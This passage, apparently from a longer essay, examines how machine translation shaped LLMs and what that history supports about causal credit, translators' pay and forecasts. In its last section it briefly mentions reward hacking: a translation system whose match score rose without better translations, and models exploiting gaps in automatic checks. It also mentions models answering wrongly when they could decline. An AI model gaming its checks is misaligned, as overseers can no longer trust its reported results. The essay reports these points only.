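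By the end of 2025, general LLMs were well ahead of the commercial translation services in tests by Tencent, a Chinese technology company. *HY-MT1.5 Technical Report* (2025) introduced the company's own translation models and compared them with other systems on FLORES-200, a set of Wikipedia sentences, and on texts from WMT's 2025 contest. The scores are from XCOMET-XXL, a neural network that rates translations, and higher is better.

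| System | Type | FLORES-200, to and from English | WMT 2025 texts |
|---|---|---|---|
| HY-MT1.5, 7 billion parameters | Translation model built from an LLM | 0.91 | 0.62 |
| Gemini 3.0 Pro | General LLM | 0.94 | 0.55 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | General LLM | 0.92 | 0.50 |
| Microsoft's translator | Commercial service | 0.89 | 0.40 |
| Google's translator | Commercial service | 0.77 | 0.39 |

Gemini led on the Wikipedia sentences, while Tencent's much smaller specialist model led on the WMT texts. Tencent also led on the WMT texts by a second neural measure, but by a smaller margin, 0.69 to 0.66. Tencent chose and ran the tests itself, and the contest's own rankings rely on human judges. In Tencent's only test with human raters, bilingual experts gave a 1.8-billion-parameter version 2.74 out of 4 for translation between Chinese and English, against 2.69 for Microsoft and 2.34 for Google. That test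 did not include a general LLM.

Tencent built its specialist model from a general LLM pretrained on next-word prediction. It continued the pretraining on monolingual text in many languages and on parallel text, then trained the model on translation instructions. Finally, it used reinforcement learning, with a reward based on another LLM's scores of each translation for accuracy, fluency, consistency, cultural fit and readability. This last stage is much like Google's 2016 experiment, except that Google based the reward on a count of matching word sequences.

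The 1.8-billion-parameter version also learned from the larger one. It translated about a million monolingual texts in 33 languages, and training reduced the average of

log[π(y | x) / τ(y | x)]

where π is the probability that the small model gives to its own translation y of the text x, and τ is the probability that the large model gives to the same translation. The ratio has the same form as OpenAI's 2019 penalty for GPT-2, but here it pulled a small model towards a better translator, and this stage of the training needed no human translations.

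## What the history supports about causes, credit and forecasts

Some writers conclude from the history of machine translation that translation research caused LLMs, or that AI companies owe translators credit and pay. Others use translation to explain what a chatbot does or to predict how far it will improve. Each of these arguments depends on a premise that the history does not establish.

### Three strengths of causal claim

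The claim that translation research caused LLMs can mean that certain methods arose there, that translation research led to those methods sooner, or that nobody would have found them otherwise. Papers and testimony can show where a method arose, but judging whether translation research sped up its discovery requires estimating how long other researchers would have taken to find it. For example, LLMs got their subword tokens from a translation paper, but speech researchers already had a similar method, so the delay without that paper would probably have been short.

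The sociologist Robert Merton argued in *Resistance to the Systematic Study of Multiple Discoveries in Science* (1963) that a discovery becomes "virtually inevitable" once the necessary knowledge and tools exist and enough investigators are working on the problem. His evidence was the many discoveries that more than one scientist had made independently, including about 150 listed in 1922. *Some Comments on Multiple Discovery in Mathematics* (2014) quotes his bolder hypothesis, that discoveries made only once are the exceptions that need explaining, and replies that historians can still study individual theorems and the clever people who found them.

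Lists of this kind do not show how often ideas have a second discoverer. Clancy, in *How common is independent discovery?*, reviews attempts to measure this. A 1966 survey of scientists and a study of protein structures both suggest that a second team is doing the same work in about 2 to 3 percent of cases. If p is the chance that someone else publishes an idea in a given year, the chance that nobody does so within 20 years is

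(1 − p)²⁰

With p at 2 to 3 percent, an ordinary idea has a 54 to 67 percent chance of staying undiscovered for two decades. Important problems attract more people, which raises p, and at 10 percent the chance falls to 12 percent. Clancy concludes that someone else would usually have found an idea whose importance was visible in advance, but might not have found one whose importance became clear only in retrospect.

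On this reasoning, attention would probably have been developed even without the group that introduced it. By 2014 several groups could see that fixed vectors were failing on long sentences, and similar mechanisms appeared in other work at about the same time. Pretraining on next-word prediction would probably have been developed anyway too, since four groups pursued it between 2015 and 2018. The Transformer is a harder case, because some of its first readers saw nothing special in it. But researchers had already used self-attention for reading and entailment, so its main component had more than one source.

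Li, Lin and Wu (2025), in *Is Science Inevitable?*, tested Merton's view on 12,564 highly cited papers that had displaced an earlier paper on the same problem. They found that several papers often displaced the same predecessor, and concluded that funding and infrastructure shape how and when breakthroughs happen, but not whether they do. On that view, translation research would only have sped up the arrival of large language models. However, two papers can displace the same predecessor without being independent, and the data left out conference papers, such as the attention and Transformer papers.

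### Imagining the history without translation

Philosophers call the two sides of this debate inevitabilism and contingentism. Kinzel, in *State of the field*, doubts that historical cases can settle it. Inevitabilists can demand to see a successful rival science, which no contingentist could build alone. Whenever different researchers reach the same result, contingentists can ask whether they worked independently. For instance, three botanists rediscovered Mendel's laws of heredity in 1900, but all three had already come across Mendel's work. The same objection applies to the rival inventions of attention, since Alex Graves worked on two of them and the Montreal group discussed one of those in its paper.

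Kinzel also explains that an imagined history should differ from the real one as little as possible, because small changes are easier to assess. Removing one paper from 2014 meets this condition, but removing all translation research since 1949 does not, because it would also change who entered the field, what sponsors funded and which companies hired language researchers. Vinsel (2014), in *The Value of Counterfactual Analysis*, discusses a similar safeguard, the "constrained counterfactual", which considers only options available to people at the time. His example is a proposed bridge in St. Louis that was rejected for a rival design.

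Researchers had several such options in language modelling. Dai and Le were already pretraining recurrent networks in 2015, and Shazeer had studied how far such networks could go. In *Single Headed Attention RNN*, Merity (2019) tried to work out where this path would have led if the Transformer's inventors had never published. Working alone with one graphics processor, Merity added a single attention head to an LSTM and trained it to predict Wikipedia text one character at a time. The table gives the average bits per character on the test text, where lower is better.

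| Network | Attention heads | Parameters | Bits per character |
|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM, no attention | 0 | 51 million | 1.330 |
| LSTM, one head | 1 | 52 million | 1.076 |
| LSTM, one head per layer | 4 | 54 million | 1.068 |
| Transformer-XL, 12 layers | 160 | 41 million | 1.06 |
| Sparse Transformer | 240 | 95 million | 0.99 |

The LSTM with one attention head nearly matched a Transformer of similar size, so on this test the field could have done without the Transformer. It still needed attention, which improved the LSTM's score by about a fifth. Merity's alternate history therefore includes the mechanism that translation research had made popular.

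In *Were RNNs All We Needed?* (2024), Feng, Tung and colleagues simplified two recurrent designs, the LSTM of 1997 and the Montreal group's gated unit of 2014, so that they could train in parallel. This removed the main reason for abandoning recurrence in 2017, and the simplified networks rivalled Transformers on a range of tasks. But the paper appeared 27 years after the first design and ten years after the second, and the Transformer's success had spurred the work, so the result does not show that anyone would have built such networks by 2018.

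Gwern's *You Could've Invented Transformers* describes an imagined route to the transformer that doesn't involve translation. It starts from tables of word sequences and moves through Bengio's 2003 model to networks that merge neighbouring words, improving next-word prediction at each step. Gwern offers it as a way to teach the design, not as a forecast of what people would have done. Gwern considers the hardest step to be letting each word compute its own weights for all the others. The Montreal group worked out something close to this for translation, so the imagined route is least convincing where translation research contributed most.

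Nobody has shown that recurrent networks would have scaled to the size of GPT-3. On the AI Alignment Forum, Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes on the dangers of AI, and Paul Christiano, who led the 2017 work on learning from human preferences, debated what would have happened if someone had scaled up the best designs from before the Transformer. Yudkowsky thought they would probably have failed or levelled off. Christiano, who summed up the Transformer's history as "take the LSTM out of the LSTM with attention", replied that any design does badly far beyond the scale at which people developed it, unless they keep adjusting it along the way.

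### Ideas that fit the tools

An idea may also succeed because it suits the available hardware. *The Hardware Lottery* (Hooker, 2020) applies this explanation to neural networks, whose main algorithms existed for decades before they worked well. The computers of the time were good at long chains of varied instructions but poor at the large, repetitive multiplications that networks need. Graphics processors, which companies had developed for video games and film, handled those multiplications well. In 2012 a Google team used 16,000 ordinary processor cores to train a network to recognise cats. A year later another team did this with two ordinary cores and four graphics processors.

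The Transformer ran more efficiently on graphics processors than recurrent networks did, and Bahdanau thought that attention, too, had to wait until these processors were available. If anything that brought LLMs sooner counts as a cause, then video games were also a cause. The case for video games is arguably stronger than the case for translation, because researchers can test a network on many tasks besides translation, but nobody could have trained GPT-3 on the processors of 1995.

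*The Benchmark Lottery* (2021) extends the argument to benchmarks. A design that does well on a popular benchmark attracts more researchers, who improve it further. Translation was a favourable benchmark for self-attention because most sentences are short, and the computation self-attention needs grows with the square of the text's length. A benchmark that used whole books might have favoured a different design.

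Early success also makes alternatives harder to pursue. In *Should attention be all we need?*, Fishman and Hancox-Li (2022) argue that each decision to stay with the dominant method makes it easier to stay with it next time, because software, skills and the community have grown around it. Researchers interviewed by Gururaja and colleagues described the same effect, and one remarked that "things that software makes easy, people are going to do". In 2021, 46.7 percent of papers in the ACL archive cited BERT. The shortage of strong rivals to the Transformer is therefore poor evidence that no rival could have worked.

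Showing that LLMs needed translation research would require evidence that others failed without it. The best evidence would be a group that had the text, the processors and the same trouble with long passages, knew nothing of the translation work, and made no progress for years. The history of mathematics has a similar case from the Cold War. Clancy cites an American mathematician who had been stuck on a problem for 20 years when he learned that Soviet researchers had done a lot of work on such problems. Machine learning has no comparable case, because its researchers read one another's papers within weeks. An experiment could partly make up for this by giving recurrent networks without attention as much text, computation and tuning as GPT-3 had. Merity's test, a tiny version of that experiment, suggests that attention was hard to replace, but not that only translation research could have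 produced attention.

The intermediate claim, that translation sped up development, has much better support. Translation gave researchers free data, a score that was easy to compute and strong systems to beat, so they could show within months that attention worked, while similar mechanisms had been shown to work only on toy tasks. Nobody knows whether this saved one year or five.

### What translators are owed

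Yamada argues that because translators taught AI, justice requires asking for their consent, paying them and being transparent with them. Yamada follows the data through four stages. First, translators deliver their work to agencies, usually giving up the rights to the translation memory, and the agencies then pay less for any new sentence that resembles a stored one. Second, some agencies sell the memories or use them to train their own translation engines. Third, developers collect translations from the web without a contract. Fourth, translators who correct machine output produce pairs of errors and corrections, which are good training data. Yamada cites a January 2024 Society of Authors survey in which more than a third of the translators who responded said they had lost work to generative AI.

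The argument combines two separate claims, one to historical credit and one to consent or pay. Translators who supplied the sentence pairs and reference translations for WMT's data helped researchers test the Transformer, so they deserve a place in the history, along with the people who organised the contests. That work does not give them a claim on the first GPT, which used the Transformer's decoder but was not trained on parallel text. A claim to consent or pay depends on whether a developer used a particular person's work to train a particular model, and it would be just as strong if the Transformer had come from speech recognition.

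Other writers can make the same claim, and they wrote most of the text. Google's researchers divided PaLM's training text into pieces and found translated sentences in only 0.34 percent of them. If developers paid by the word, nearly all the money would go to journalists, novelists, programmers and people who post online. Merity wrote of language models in general that the people who created the datasets "are doing the intellectual work". Yamada partly accepts this, calling translators a leading case for illustrators, lawyers, teachers and programmers, but then the claim is about all such work, and little of it is special to translators.

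Translators' share of the training text may still understate their contribution. When Google's researchers deleted the passages with translations, their smaller model's translation score fell by more than half. Their larger model's score fell much less, and the experiment measured only translation, so it is weak evidence of what translators contributed to a chatbot's skill at programming. Translators have a much stronger case against companies that sell translation engines trained on their translation memories, or that deliberately add parallel text to an LLM's training data, as Tencent did.

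Companies can also object that clients have already paid for the work and own it. Yamada answers that the fee covered a translation for people to read, but that clients have treated it as covering every later use. This reply is persuasive for contracts signed before anyone trained machines on translations, but less so for recent ones.

Copyright gives translators little help because it protects their wording but not their style, judgement or habits, which Yamada considers more valuable. Japanese law generally allows companies to analyse works statistically if the purpose is not to enjoy them, which Yamada calls "appropriation without consumption". In the European Union, rights holders can opt out of commercial mining of their work, and developers of general-purpose models must publish a summary of their training content. American courts decide case by case. In June 2025 two judges found that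 training LLMs on books was fair use. In September 2026 an appeals court upheld a ruling against a company that had trained a legal research tool on another firm's case summaries.

Yamada proposes contract clauses that require consent and payment for AI training, and trusts that would bargain for translators collectively, as music-rights societies do for composers. He also wants machine-readable labels for refusing training, and a Japanese law with a right to opt out and a duty to disclose. The contract clauses look the most practical, since they concern work not yet delivered and do not require anyone to prove what a model contains. The trusts would have trouble dividing the money, because no accepted method measures how much one translation contributed to a model. Disclosure would help with both, and is worth having even for someone who rejects Yamada's history.

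### The chatbot as a translator

In *The Unlikely Roots of Large Language Models*, Ng compares how a translator maps one sentence to another with how a chatbot maps "a prompt to a generated response". Both systems choose each word using the input and the words already written, so the formula for learning from sentence pairs also describes a chatbot, with the prompt in place of the source sentence. Instruction tuning uses pairs of inputs and good outputs, much as translation does. These similarities make it less surprising that a network tested on translation could be adapted to answering questions.

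Answering a prompt differs from translating a sentence in where the content comes from. A source sentence contains nearly everything its translation should say, but the prompt "Who wrote *A Room of One's Own*?" does not contain the answer, which the model has to have learned in pretraining. Zhang and Bowman's experiment gives a rough idea of how much a source sentence helps in predicting its translation. Their translation system had a perplexity of about 9 (3.2 bits per word), and their forward language model had a perplexity of about 81 (6.3 bits per word). The two networks were predicting different languages, so the comparison is inexact, but knowing the source seems to have removed about half of the uncertainty.

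A bilingual reader can find the errors in a translation by comparing it with its source, but someone who asks a chatbot a factual question has no source text on the page to check the answer against. The source also tightly limits what counts as a good translation, while a request for a story or a business plan has countless good responses, so BLEU would be nearly useless for scoring them. The comparison with translation also doesn't cover an agent that runs a program, reads the error message and tries again, because much of its input arrives only after it has begun to act.

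### Forecasts from translation

Forecasters like translation because it has a long record of scores. Yudkowsky and Christiano used it to test their expectations about progress. Christiano predicted fairly smooth progress, while Yudkowsky left more room for sudden jumps. Christiano said that it would count strongly against his view if DeepMind matched Google Brain's translation results the next year with a tenth of the computation. He also conceded that the Transformer counted against it, because he believed the Transformer had improved on earlier translation systems by a factor of 100.

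Yudkowsky had suggested in the debate that someone check the number, and the Transformer paper's figures suggest a smaller jump. The best earlier single network in both German and French was the system with mixture-of-experts layers. The base Transformer beat it in German with about a sixth of the training computation, and the large Transformer beat it in French with about a fifth. The saving reaches 23-fold in German and 52-fold in French only in comparison with ensembles of several networks. The size of the jump therefore depends on which earlier system a forecaster compares the Transformer with.

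The University of Edinburgh essay of March 2025 based a broader forecast on machine translation's uneven quality across languages. Google Translate grew from three languages in 2006 to 249, which is still less than 4 percent of the world's languages, and it works well for only a few of the 249. The essay argued that LLMs face the same limit because their training text underrepresents most tasks, developers have already used most of the internet, and synthetic data and human feedback had had limited success in translation. It predicted that LLMs would be "excellent at a few tasks, mediocre in others, and unreliable elsewhere".

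As of December 2026, the first part looks much too cautious. Models often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more, and they have proved mathematical results that had been open for decades. No training text contained those proofs, so the supply of examples cannot limit models in the way supposed in the essay.

The argument is weakest where it compares a task to a language. A model cannot work out the words of a language it has never seen, but it can often do an unfamiliar task by combining skills it has learned from others. Mathematics and programming also have reliable automatic checks, which translation lacks. Software can check a proof or test a program, so models can train on problems without being given the solutions. Google's 2016 translation system could train only against a score based on matching words, and the score rose without the translations getting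 better. The limited success of such methods in translation was a poor guide to tasks with better checks, though models can learn to exploit gaps in those checks too.

The essay's prediction of unreliability has held up better. It mentioned lawyers who had trusted ChatGPT output citing nonexistent court cases. Some of the leading models of late 2026 still often give a wrong answer to a factual question when they could decline to answer. Whether a model guesses or declines probably depends less on the amount of text in its training data than on how its developer trains it to handle uncertainty. The essay was therefore right that strong and unreliable performance would coexist, but the explanation it borrowed from translation, a shortage of data, accounts for little of the pattern.
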